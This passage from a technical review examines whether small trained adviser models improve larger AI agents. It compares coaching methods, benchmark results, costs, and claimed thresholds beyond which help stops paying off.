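Ten attempts with coaching did clearly better than doubling the token limit, but they can use up to about 238,000 tokens, more than seven times the doubled limit. The actual difference in token use was smaller because the agent's answers became shorter as the notes improved. The paper doesn't compare coaching with ten independent attempts and a vote, which would be a more demanding baseline. It also doesn't report a doubled-limit result for the 8B agent.

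### The same small coach with different agents

Polezhaev and colleagues' method, Caddie, has the agent ask for advice during a run, so it tests coaching without a second attempt. Their trained coaches all had 4 billion parameters, and they describe the effect of the coach's size as unverified, but they compared two untrained coaches of very different sizes, Qwen3-4B and Kimi K3. The table shows four agents' success rates, in percent, on MuSiQue questions with the source passages supplied.

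| Agent | Alone | Untrained 4B coach | Untrained Kimi K3 coach | Trained 4B coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |

The larger untrained coach was better for the two weaker agents and worse for the two stronger ones. Kimi K3 scored lower with a copy of itself as coach than with the 4B coach, and it scored highest with no coach. Each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But both stronger agents also did worse with Kimi K3 as coach than with the 4B coach when they had to search Wikipedia for the evidence.

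The coach's training mattered more than its size for all four agents. The trained coach's gain fell from 25.3 points for the weakest agent to 9.3 for the strongest, partly because strong agents have fewer failures to fix. As a share of the agent's failures, the gain was 32% for Qwen3-4B, probably because the coach had trained with it, and between 17% and 20% for the other three. So these results show no lower threshold and no clear loss of value as agents get larger. When agents had to search Wikipedia, the gains didn't follow agent size or baseline score: they were 10.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 6.2 for Kimi K3 and 0.8 for each of the other two.

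Another experiment made an agent more capable without making it larger. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the 4B agent on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, which raised its success rate from 21.6% to 49.7%. The original coach then added only 2.0 points, while a new coach trained with the improved agent added 13.9, bringing it to 63.6%. The improved agent evidently still benefited from help, though of a different kind. On the Wikipedia version, the original coach added 4.8 points and the new one 3.7, so retraining the coach isn't always worthwhile.

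### Search more, or stop searching?

The best advice for a coach to give depends on the agent's habits. Polezhaev and colleagues tested this on DeepDive, a set of difficult questions that require web searches, using a coach trained on the Wikipedia version of MuSiQue. On 64 questions, the coach raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 27.0% to 34.4%. Qwen3.8-27B's rate rose from 48.8% to 49.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

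The 4B agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence, so it benefited most when the coach suggested a specific search. The 27B agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and another search could distract it. It benefited most when the coach told it to answer with the evidence it already had.

In one case, an agent had already found the paper title it was asked for. An untrained 4B coach recommended checking the university affiliation of a textbook's co-author, and the agent spent the rest of its budget on that check without submitting a valid title. In a matching run, the trained coach told the agent to submit the title, and the agent succeeded.

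The comparison isn't a randomised test, because the agents chose when to ask and the coach chose what to advise. A suggestion to answer now is likely to come when the agent is already close to success, which makes that advice look better than it is. But the explanation fits another result, in which a coach that had trained with supplied passages lowered the 27B agent's DeepDive score to 44.5%. A small coach's habits can therefore hurt performance on a new task.

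The smaller agent didn't always gain more. On 40 customer-service tasks for an online shop, the Wikipedia-trained coach raised the 27B agent's score by 7.8 points and the 4B agent's by 4.1.

### When the coach's ability counts

The experiments that found little effect of coach size mostly compared coaches between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Gandhi and colleagues included a much stronger coach, Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified bugs that their six coding agents fixed. The middle columns show results with 4B and 8B coaches trained only by imitating Opus, and the last column shows results with Opus itself as coach.

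| Agent | Alone | Trained 4B coach | Trained 8B coach | Opus 4.6 coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 9.8 | 13.0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 27.6 | 29.4 | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 31.2 | 31.4 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 35.2 | 37.6 | – |

The 8B coach did better than the 4B coach with every agent, but by only 0.2 to 3.2 points. The second stage of training, on critiques that Opus had ranked, put the 4B coach ahead of the 8B one with four of the six agents. Opus raised the score of each agent it coached by about 18 points, although it too was told to give only high-level direction. A coach's ability can therefore matter a great deal, even though doubling the size of a small coach makes little difference.

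The agents also differed in how much coaching helped them. Four of them fixed 19% to 22% of the bugs alone, but the 8B coach raised their scores by anywhere from 5.2 to 16.0 points. GLM-4.7-Flash, which gained the most, submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs when working alone and in 83% with the 8B coach. Reminders to finish may help an agent like this more than technical insight, and a small coach is good enough to give those reminders.

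The coach's ability matters most when its message contains the method for solving the task. In Wang and colleagues' coding experiment, Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems without a coach and 50.9% with plans from Qwen3.5-27B, an older and weaker model of the same size. With plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, it solved 71.1%. The plans set out data structures, the order of operations and how to handle special cases, so a mistake in the plan could easily end up in the program.

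*Planner Matters!* makes a similar point about web agents. In this study, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, split the work between a planner that sets each subgoal, an actor that clicks and types, and a memory manager that retrieves relevant past experience. They changed the size of one model at a time and fitted a line to the results:

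success rate = α · log(model size) + β

The slope α, which measures how much success improves with size, was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Planning needed the most capable model, but this planner directs the whole task, which is more than most coaches do. WebCoach's coach is more like the memory manager, which may be why GPT-4o was no better than Qwen3-8B as the coach.

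Even a model that only records information can limit the agent if the agent never sees the original. In one test from *MemoryTax* (2026), models answered questions from a store of facts that a model had extracted from earlier conversations. With a store that GPT-4o-mini had written, GPT-4o-mini scored 43% and the far stronger Claude Opus 5.5 only 45%, because Opus couldn't recover what the weaker model had left out. With a store that Opus had written, GPT-4o-mini scored 66% and Opus 87%.

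*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports a similar effect for free-form notes. A Llama model's accuracy rose by 9.9 points when it read a Qwen model's notes instead of its own, and the Qwen model's accuracy fell by 13.3 points when it read Llama's. The effect disappeared when both models filled in a fixed set of fields. A small coach that has to pass on facts may therefore do better filling in fixed fields than writing free-form notes.

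## Can a small trained adviser improve a frontier model?

In several experiments, small trained coaches (most papers call them advisers) have improved frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They helped mainly when training had taught them something the agent didn't know, such as a user's tastes or the traps in a particular kind of task. Untrained small coaches often made the agent perform worse.

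Researchers had already trained small models to steer large ones. Directional Stimulus Prompting (2023) trained a small model to write a hint for each input, such as keywords for a summary. Matryoshka Pilot (2025) trained one to split a long task into parts for the large model. Asawa and colleagues note that both methods need an expert's examples to get started and restrict the form of the hint. Their own method, Advisor Models, doesn't need those examples or restrict the hint's form.

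### Training with a cheap agent

In Advisor Models, a coach can advise before the agent starts (the two-step form), after the agent has written a draft (the three-step form), or throughout a longer task such as fixing bugs (the multi-turn form). In the multi-turn form, the coach gives advice, the agent takes five steps, and the coach reads what happened and advises again. This repeats until the run ends.

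The coach learns from the agent's final scores by the same method as in Learning to Coach. This requires just the agent's outputs, so it works with a model available only through a paid service, but it takes many calls. With 200 examples, 20 passes through them and 8 pieces of advice per example on each pass, the agent has to answer 32,000 times. Asawa and colleagues estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained their coaches with cheaper agents, such as GPT-4o mini, and used the coaches with frontier models without further training.

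For bug fixing, they wanted the agent to take fewer steps without fixing fewer bugs, so they set the reward to 0 if the bug remained and otherwise to:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

A fix in 10 steps earns 0.875 and a fix in 30 steps earns 0.625, so even a slow fix earns much more than a failure. The bugs all came from one Python library, Tenacity. Asawa and colleagues removed training bugs that the cheap agent failed to fix in all five attempts, because they would have taught the coach little. Before training, the coach responded to one bug report with a four-step plan and sample code, but after training it gave a single search command to find the relevant lines.

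### Cheap and frontier agents side by side

The table shows how the same coaches performed with the cheap agents they trained with and with frontier agents. The translation score, chrF, measures how closely a translation matches a reference, character by character. Kalamang is a language with very little written material.

| Task | Cheap agent | Alone | With coach | Frontier agent | Alone | With coach |
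|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English (chrF) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Tax calculations (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 76.8 | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Bug fixing (average steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

On translation, the gain from coaching shrank from 12.7 points for GPT-4o mini to 1.6 for GPT-5. This is partly because GPT-5 had less room to improve. A human expert scored 51.6, which was 18.5 points above GPT-4o mini's uncoached score but only 5.4 above GPT-5's. But the coach also closed a smaller share of the gap to the expert for GPT-5, 30% compared with 69%. The same coach raised Claude 4.5 Haiku from 40.2 to 45.1. The three agents started 13 points apart and finished within 3 points of each other, as if the coach supplied a fixed amount of knowledge about Kalamang and GPT-5 already had most of it.

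On tax calculations, coaching raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 12.0 points and GPT-5.2's by 18.4. The two agents had about the same room to improve, because GPT-5.2 did hardly better alone than GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt already contained the full filing instructions, so the coach had no document that the agent lacked, but it had practised on 75 cases and probably learned which mistakes to look for in a draft. GPT-5.2 may have been better at acting on the corrections. With only 25 test cases, though, the difference between the two gains is less than two cases. The result shows that the coach could still help a frontier model, but not that it helped GPT-5.2 more than GPT-4.1 mini.

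In bug fixing, both agents solved about as many bugs with the coach as without it, and took fewer steps. Gemini 3 Pro's steps fell from 31.7 to 26.3, a 17% reduction. The paper's abstract reports 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### What the coach has to know

The hidden-preference tests show most clearly what a coach can learn. In one of them, five users each wanted reviews of a certain length, from 10 to 1,000 words, and the coach had to work out the lengths from this reward:

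reward = 1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length)

One user wanted a 10-word review. For a review of *Frankenstein*, the coach recommended 500 to 600 words before training and 8 to 10 after. GPT-4o mini's average reward with the trained coach was 0.94 out of 1. The model did worse when its prompt listed every user's preference instead. With 100 users, the list made almost no difference (0.63, compared with 0.62 without it), while a coach raised the reward to 0.85. The coach therefore helped even when the agent had the same facts, because it picked out the relevant one and turned it into an instruction.

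Asawa and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coach for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. The coach brought no significant improvement, which they suggest is because models like this are already "maxed-out" at maths. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative LLM Inference via Planning for Efficient Reasoning*, measured GPT-4o mini at 73.8% on the same set, which left room to improve on about a quarter of the problems. The coach evidently had no advice that would help.

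When the agent's weights are available, training the agent directly works better than coaching it. Asawa and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter coach for a 7-billion-parameter agent on Kalamang, which raised the score from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the agent itself raised it to 42.4. Coaching produced about 70% of the gain from direct training, which makes it a reasonable substitute when the agent's weights aren't available.

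### Learning from a stronger teacher

A coach that learns by trial and error can only learn to give advice that it happens to write during training. Another option is to train it to imitate a stronger model's advice, as Gandhi and colleagues did.

Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *ExecTune*, used this method to train a coach with 1.7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a problem and its solution and wrote a strategy, which the agent then tried to follow. If the agent failed, Sonnet revised the strategy. The small model learned to imitate the strategies that worked, and then trained further with this reward:

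reward = *V* × (*R* + β + γ*J* − κ × max(0, *R*₀ − *R*))

*V* is 1 if the strategy has the required format and 0 otherwise. *R* and *R*₀ are the agent's results with and without the strategy. *J* is another model's rating of the strategy, which drops to 0 if the strategy gives away the answer. β, γ and κ are weights. The last term targets the disruption rate by penalising the coach for ruining runs that would have succeeded.

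On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this coach raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 70.9% to 93.6%, while a coach trained with the Advisor Models recipe raised it to 84.6%. But the small model solved 73.4% alone, so it was not weaker than the agent it coached. KodCode, a set of programming problems, is a better test of a weaker coach, because the small model solved 47.5% alone and Claude 3 Haiku solved 68.7%. With the coach's strategies, Claude 3 Haiku solved 84.0%.

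Some of that gain probably comes from what the coach learned from Sonnet. One of the coach's strategies mentions what "the gold solution uses", a phrase it apparently picked up from Sonnet's notes, since it never saw a solution during the test. The two agents were also cheap, older models, so the results don't show that the method would help a frontier model. Giving Haiku worked examples instead of coaching helped much less, but Lingam and colleagues report no baseline in which Haiku made several attempts and took a vote.

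They also argue theoretically for matching advice to the agent. Let α be the average chance that the agent succeeds with the coach's strategy. Assuming that the agent behaves like a stronger model whenever it succeeds, they prove that on a question marked right or wrong, the coached agent's expected score trails the stronger model's by at most 2(1 − α). This bound is loose, since at α = 0.5 it is already 1, the largest possible gap. But it explains why they trained the coach on strategies its agent could carry out, rather than those Sonnet thought best.

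*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) applied a similar idea to a finance research agent at the company Samaya AI. A user might ask such an agent for a company's revenue by product when the company publishes only percentages. A good agent would give the percentages and explain that dollar figures aren't available, but one without that information may invent them.

To find advice that would prevent such errors, Koyluoglu had a strong model describe the agent's failures and group them into a fixed list of 103 general instructions. The agent then answered 1,819 training questions under each of four strategies. Given all the answers and their grades, a strong model chose the advice that would have helped most. Finally, an 8-billion-parameter coach learned to predict that advice from the question alone.

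On 220 test questions, the coach raised the share of grading criteria that the agent met from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent had already led this benchmark, which Koyluoglu helped write. Most of the benefit came from the general instructions, such as covering every company named in the question. In a separate test using the strong model's own advice, removing the general instructions eliminated the gain. Each test ran only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

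The same method helped a 4-billion-parameter agent in a simulated shop, where its rate of perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%. Telling it which options to click, such as the right size, was enough to raise the rate to 19.4%. These options were already in the shopping request, and a simple text-matching rule could have extracted them. On database questions, the most useful advice was which tables to use. The coach couldn't see the database, so it had to make the same guess that the agent was getting wrong, and accuracy rose by only 3.1 percentage points. Rerunning each question with the strategy that proved best in hindsight would have raised accuracy by 11.3 points.

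### Learning from what worked

In *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance*, Cho, Bonadiman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to coach Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B, without using a stronger teacher. The coach adds a short text to each task, such as a summary, a list of common mistakes or a proposed answer. It first learns to imitate texts that led the agent to succeed, then trains on pairs in which one text led to success and the other to failure.

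Cho and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 21% across ten scores. The average gain in percentage points was 4.1. More than half of the 21% comes from GPT-OSS's score on Humanity's Last Exam, which rose from 2.5% to 5.3%, or about 12 more correct answers out of roughly 430. The 21% is also the result from the best of ten training rounds, judged by the test results themselves. The next five rounds gave improvements between 11% and 17%.

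The largest gain in percentage points, on Spider, is more convincing. With coaching, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on this test of writing database queries rose from 64.1% to 82.3%. The small model reached only 49.5% when Cho and colleagues trained it to write the queries itself, so a weaker model clearly helped a stronger one. About half of the gain may be specific to Spider, because a coach trained on another database benchmark raised the score only to 73.0%.

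Some of this help isn't advice in the usual sense. With GPT-OSS as the agent, the coach mostly wrote pairs of right and wrong answers on Spider, and it wrote only answers on a set of graduate-level questions. A larger coach, with 4 billion parameters, raised GPT-OSS's scores by 2.6 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the smaller one. The paper reports a 27% improvement with the larger coach only because its table compares GPT-OSS's coached scores with Sonnet's unaided ones.

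When a run contains many pieces of advice, its final result doesn't show which of them mattered. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second source of feedback. After an imperfect run, another model reads the record and suggests better advice at up to five points. Some suggestions are correct but useless. For example, an agent may search for flights well but guess the passenger's ID number when it makes a booking. Better advice about searching wouldn't help, but advice to look up the number would prevent the failure.

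To choose which suggestions to learn from, the method estimates how much the original advice influenced the agent at each point. It does this with the coach's own predictions of the agent's response:

*c* = average over the response's tokens of [log *P*(token with advice) − log *P*(token without advice)]

If *c* is far from zero in either direction, the advice made the response much more or less predictable. The coach learns from a suggestion only if its *c* is further from zero than 95% of the values for advice from unrelated tasks. The coach can also stay silent, and this test isn't applied to suggestions for those moments.

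Agrawal and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter coaches for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns, the coaches raised Gemini's score from 57.8% to 67.8% and Claude's from 54.9% to 63.1%. With coaches trained only on final results, as in Advisor Models, the scores were 61.4% and 58.9%. Choosing the suggestions at random gave 62.9% and 60.6%, so the rule for selecting suggestions accounts for most of the improvement over training on final results alone. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which makes it more reliable than most results in this area.

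The small coaches also did better than the agents' own models did as coaches. When each agent was coached by an untrained copy of itself, Gemini reached 59.2% and Claude reached 60.4%. The trained coach raised Gemini's score by only 2.5 points on ordinary tasks, but by 11 to 15 points on tasks with a missing tool, missing information or a very long context. The coach had practised on tasks with the same difficulties and may have learned to expect them.

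### Harm from untrained coaches

The next table compares agents working alone, with an untrained small coach, and with a trained one. Scores are percentages, except those for Kalamang. The five mixed tests are from Cho and colleagues.

| Task | Agent | Alone | Untrained coach | Trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Bug fixing (bugs fixed) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
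| Kalamang to English (chrF) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| BFCL-v3 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.8 | 56.1 | 67.8 |
| BFCL-v3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
| Five mixed tests (average) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.7 | 43.1 | 48.5 |
| Five mixed tests (average) | GPT-OSS-120B | 46.8 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| GSM8K | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.9 | 73.5 | 93.6 |
| KodCode | Claude 3 Haiku | 68.7 | 72.6 | 84.0 |

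The untrained coach lowered the score in five of the nine rows. The worst case was tax, where the agent revised its draft in response to poor advice. In bug fixing, the untrained coach saved slightly more steps than the trained one but left more bugs unfixed. Training brought the success rate back to its original level and kept most of the reduction in steps.

Cho and colleagues report an 8% improvement from their untrained coach, but this figure again comes from averaging relative gains. The coach lowered six of the ten scores, and the average score fell by 1.4 percentage points. The clearest exception is Lingam and colleagues' untrained coach, which gave both agents a small improvement, perhaps because their prompts allowed them to ignore the strategy.

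Lee and colleagues found a similar effect with short plans. On MATH-500, GPT-4o mini's score dropped from 73.8% to 70.6% with plans from a 3-billion-parameter model and to 69.6% with plans from a 1-billion-parameter one. The score rose to 76.2% when GPT-4o mini used its own plans.

Without training, a more capable coach can lower a model's score about as much as a small one. On a set of telecom customer-service tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.5% alone, 83.6% when coached by its own model and 83.3% when coached by the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. With the trained coach it scored 92.4%, even though that coach had never practised on these tasks.

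### Using a coach with a different agent

A coach can often help an agent it didn't train with, even one from another developer. Asawa and colleagues' bug-fixing coach, which had trained with a Gemini model, cut GPT-5's average number of steps from 8.1 to 7.1 without reducing the number of bugs fixed. Their review-length coach, which had trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reward from 0.43 to 0.84. Caddie's coaches also helped several agents they hadn't trained with.

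When Agrawal and colleagues swapped the coaches they had trained for Gemini and Claude, each agent did worse than with its own coach. The swapped coaches still beat coaches trained only on final results by 3.1 points with both agents. Koyluoglu hasn't tested transfer, but expects advice about the question, such as where to find a figure, to carry over to other agents better than advice about one agent's blind spots.

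Trained coaches transfer less well to new tasks than to new agents. Agrawal and colleagues tried their BFCL-v3 coaches on four other tests of tool use, where the average gain was 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude, compared with 10.0 and 8.2 on BFCL-v3. A badly matched coach isn't always harmful. When Asawa and colleagues applied coaches trained for personalisation to MATH-500, GPT-4o mini's accuracy hardly changed. Irrelevant notes did much more damage in Learning to Coach, but the agents were smaller.

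### What it costs

A small coach is cheap to run. Cho and colleagues' coach writes its text in 15 to 30 milliseconds and took about an hour and a half to train on one cloud machine. The extra work of using the advice can cost more. Samaya's finance agent cost $0.93 per question alone and $1.14 with a coach, partly because it had to read the advice and act on it.

The agent also has a high-effort setting, which met 56.0% of the criteria for $1.81 per question. The coached agent scored 0.6 points higher, a difference too small to mean anything, but it cost 37% less. However, preparing the training data took about 7,300 runs of the agent at roughly a dollar each. At $0.67 saved per question, it would take about 10,000 questions to recover that cost.

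A coach can also save money by making a cheaper agent good enough to use in place of a more expensive one. Lingam and colleagues report that a coached Claude 3.5 Haiku came within 1.7 percentage points of Claude Sonnet 4 at 38% lower cost.

In other systems, the savings come from giving the small model part of the work. COPE, built by Lee and colleagues, needs no training. A 2.4-billion-parameter model plans and answers each problem eight times, and the system accepts the most common answer if at least three-quarters of the attempts agree. Otherwise, the large model writes a plan, and the small model tries again. If fewer than half of those attempts agree, the large model solves the problem with its own plan.

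COPE solved 75.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o alone, and cut the cost of using GPT-4o by 45%. When the large model was GPT-4o mini, the small model supplied the final answer to 354 of the 500 problems. But the small model in COPE only receives advice, so these results are not evidence that a small model can coach a large one.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) puts a small model in charge of the whole task. The model has 8 billion parameters and decides at each step whether to search the web, run code or pass a question to another model, such as GPT-5. Its reward during training depended on accuracy, cost, speed and the user's preferences among the tools. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code tools. It cost an average of 9.2 cents per question across that test and a second one, while GPT-5 cost 30.2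 cents.

In this arrangement the small model is the agent and GPT-5 is one of its tools, so the result shows skill at assigning work rather than giving advice. General ability alone doesn't guarantee that skill. When GPT-5 had the same choice of models and tools, it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5 mini and scored 21.2%.

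## Does outside help lose its value as agents get stronger?

Some kinds of help lose value as agents improve, and a few start to do harm. But no one has found a success rate above which help reliably stops being useful. The evidence on small trained coaches is mixed. One translation coach helped GPT-5 far less than it helped GPT-4o mini, while a tax coach helped the newer agent more. The largest study of the question, which covers teams of agents, puts the limit at a success rate of about 45%.

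### The 45% rule

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work among the other agents and checks what they return. In a decentralised team, agents debate with each other. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct exchanges between agents. Teams and single agents had the same prompts and tools and roughly the same number of reasoning tokens, so every message between agents used tokens that could have gone into the task.

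These results are only indirect evidence about coaching, because team members do part of the work while a coach only advises, and in most of these teams every member was the same model. But messages from teammates can distract or mislead an agent, just as a coach's hints can, so both kinds of help might lose value for similar reasons.

The table shows average success rates across the models.

| Tasks | One agent (%) | Best kind of team (%) | Change (points) |
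|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | +2.9 |
| Terminal commands | 34.4 | 35.0 | +0.6 |
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +28.2 |
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 51.1 | −1.1 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −22.2 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 66.4 | +3.5 |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where agents can read company filings, news and market data at the same time. They did worst on crafting, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team of three gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

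The kind of task matters as much as the baseline. Financial analysis and terminal commands had almost the same baseline, but the best teams gained 28 points on financial analysis and less than a point on terminal commands.

### Where the 45% comes from

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that estimates a system's success rate from features of the model, the team and the task. They expressed each feature as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. If *P* is the single agent's success rate on that scale, the terms behind the threshold are:

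effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

This reaches zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline. The paper gives this as a baseline of about 45%, but the averages in the table suggest it should be slightly higher, because the average baseline was already about 46%.

The estimate is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exactly right, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

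The claim that teamwork loses value as the baseline rises depends on the second number. Its p-value is 0.004 if all 260 results are treated as independent, but 0.105 after correcting for similarity among results from the same set of tasks. Because the results come from only six sets, they provide much less evidence than 260 independent results would.

Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the effect of the single-agent baseline itself survives the correction. But that effect is positive, meaning that systems do better on tasks where a single agent already does well. This doesn't show that teamwork becomes less useful. Another term that survives the correction is better evidence, because it shows that kinds of team that let errors spread do relatively worse when the baseline is high.

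They also checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and task set, from bug fixing and terminal commands. It correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of them. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, so each success rate was uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The regression had also used the same results.

Models with the same general capability can differ in how well they do alone and in how much they gain from help. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, had the same score on an index of general capability, but alone they solved 45%, 36% and 34% of the web research tasks. Their best teams solved 48%, 50% and 48%. GPT-5.2 therefore gained 3 points, while the two Gemini models, which had lower baselines, each gained 14. Choosing the best of four teams after the fact overstates all three gains.

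### When a weak model directs a strong one

Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed teams on web research. This part of their study is the closest to coaching by a weaker model, although an orchestrator assigns work as well as commenting on it. The seven mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. The table shows scores, in percent, for the six that paired a strong and a weak model from the same company.

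| Strong model | Weak model | Strong model in every role | Strong directs weak | Weak directs strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 34 | 19 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43 | 37 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37 | 18 | 23 |

Replacing the strong orchestrator with a weak one lowered the GPT and Gemini teams' scores by 13 and 14 points, but the Claude team's by only one. In all three families, mixed teams scored 2 to 5 points higher with the strong model doing the work than with it in charge, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The Claude results are also doubtful, because the paper reports the all-strong team's score as 43% in one place and 32% in another. If the lower figure is right, both mixed Claude teams did better than the all-strong team.

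The six mixed decentralised teams scored 2.0 points higher on average than all-strong teams. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain largely to the stronger member. A weak model seems to do less harm as a participant in a debate than as the orchestrator.

### Testing the rule on customer service

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on agents that help customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Another model, GPT-5.2, played the customer. Each team had three agents running on the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, one that used the database, and one that answered questions about company policy. The team could use about four times as many tokens as a single agent normally needed.

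Thirteen combinations of model and company passed the technical checks. The single agent beat the team in 12 and tied in one, and teams did 28 points worse on average in the main analysis. A single agent was the better choice at every level of capability measured.

The rule predicts that a team will do worse than a single agent when the single agent scores above 45%, and better when it scores below. This was right for all ten combinations clearly above 45% but wrong for both combinations clearly below it. GPT-5 nano fell from 32.7% with a single agent to 19.3% with a team, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34.0% to 12.0%. With no limit on tokens, the Gemini team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, while the GPT-5 nano team still scored 10 points lower than the single agent.

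Two combinations are too few to reject the rule, and both involve the phone company. Flash-Lite succeeded more than 75% of the time at the other two companies, so its low score at the phone company reflects difficult tasks, not a generally weak agent.

The team was also seriously flawed because its orchestrator had no access to the descriptions of the database tools. Only 25% of its orders to change a record went through as written. When Yang and Shi added the descriptions, 13 of 18 orders went through in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the main experiment.

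With Flash-Lite on the phone company tasks, a single agent that planned and reviewed its own work, and had the descriptions available, scored 36%. That was about the same as the ordinary single agent and three times the team's score. So planning and reviewing did no harm by themselves. The team's loss came from dividing the work or from hiding the descriptions, and a coach doesn't have to do either.

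### Why a threshold is hard to find

The simplest difficulty is that strong agents have fewer failures left to fix, so they gain less from help even if it is just as good.

Luck can also create a false decline. Suppose help adds the same amount for every agent. An agent that was lucky when it worked alone will probably be less lucky in the assisted test, so its gain looks small. An unlucky agent's gain looks large for the same reason. Yang and Shi prove that, if luck in the two tests is independent, a comparison of gains with baselines from the same runs tends towards:

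apparent slope = λβ − (1 − λ)

Here β is the true slope, or how many points the gain changes for each extra point of ability. λ is the share of the variance in baseline scores due to real differences between agents. With 20 tasks and a success rate near 50%, luck has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If real ability has a standard deviation of 15 points, λ is 15²/(15² + 11²), or 0.65. Even if the help is worth the same to every agent (β = 0), the apparent slope is −0.35, so an agent with a baseline 10 points higher will seem to gain 3.5 points less.

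To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks. The estimated slope was −0.41, but its confidence interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, so the benefit of a team could fall steeply with ability or even rise. The estimate was imprecise because some models did unexpectedly well or badly at particular companies. A model's baseline can reflect easy tasks or earlier exposure to the answers as well as ability. For example, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 94.7% of the time at the phone company, more often than any of the commercial models, perhaps because it had seen the tasks in training.

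The scoring method also matters. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) gave agents "skills", which are files of written instructions for a kind of task. With partial credit, every model's score rose by a similar amount, between 5.1% and 7.4%. But when agents had to meet every requirement to score, stronger agents gained much more, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between baseline score and gain.

Suppose, for example, that a task has ten independent requirements and that help raises the chance of meeting each one by 6 percentage points.

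| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 56% | 0.1% → 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 80% → 86% | 10.7% → 22.1% | 11.4 |
| 93% → 99% | 48.4% → 90.4% | 42.0 |

The help is equally good in all three rows, but all-or-nothing scoring makes it look useless for the weak agent. Many agent benchmarks score this way, so an apparent lower threshold may come partly from the scoring.

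### Help or extra computation?

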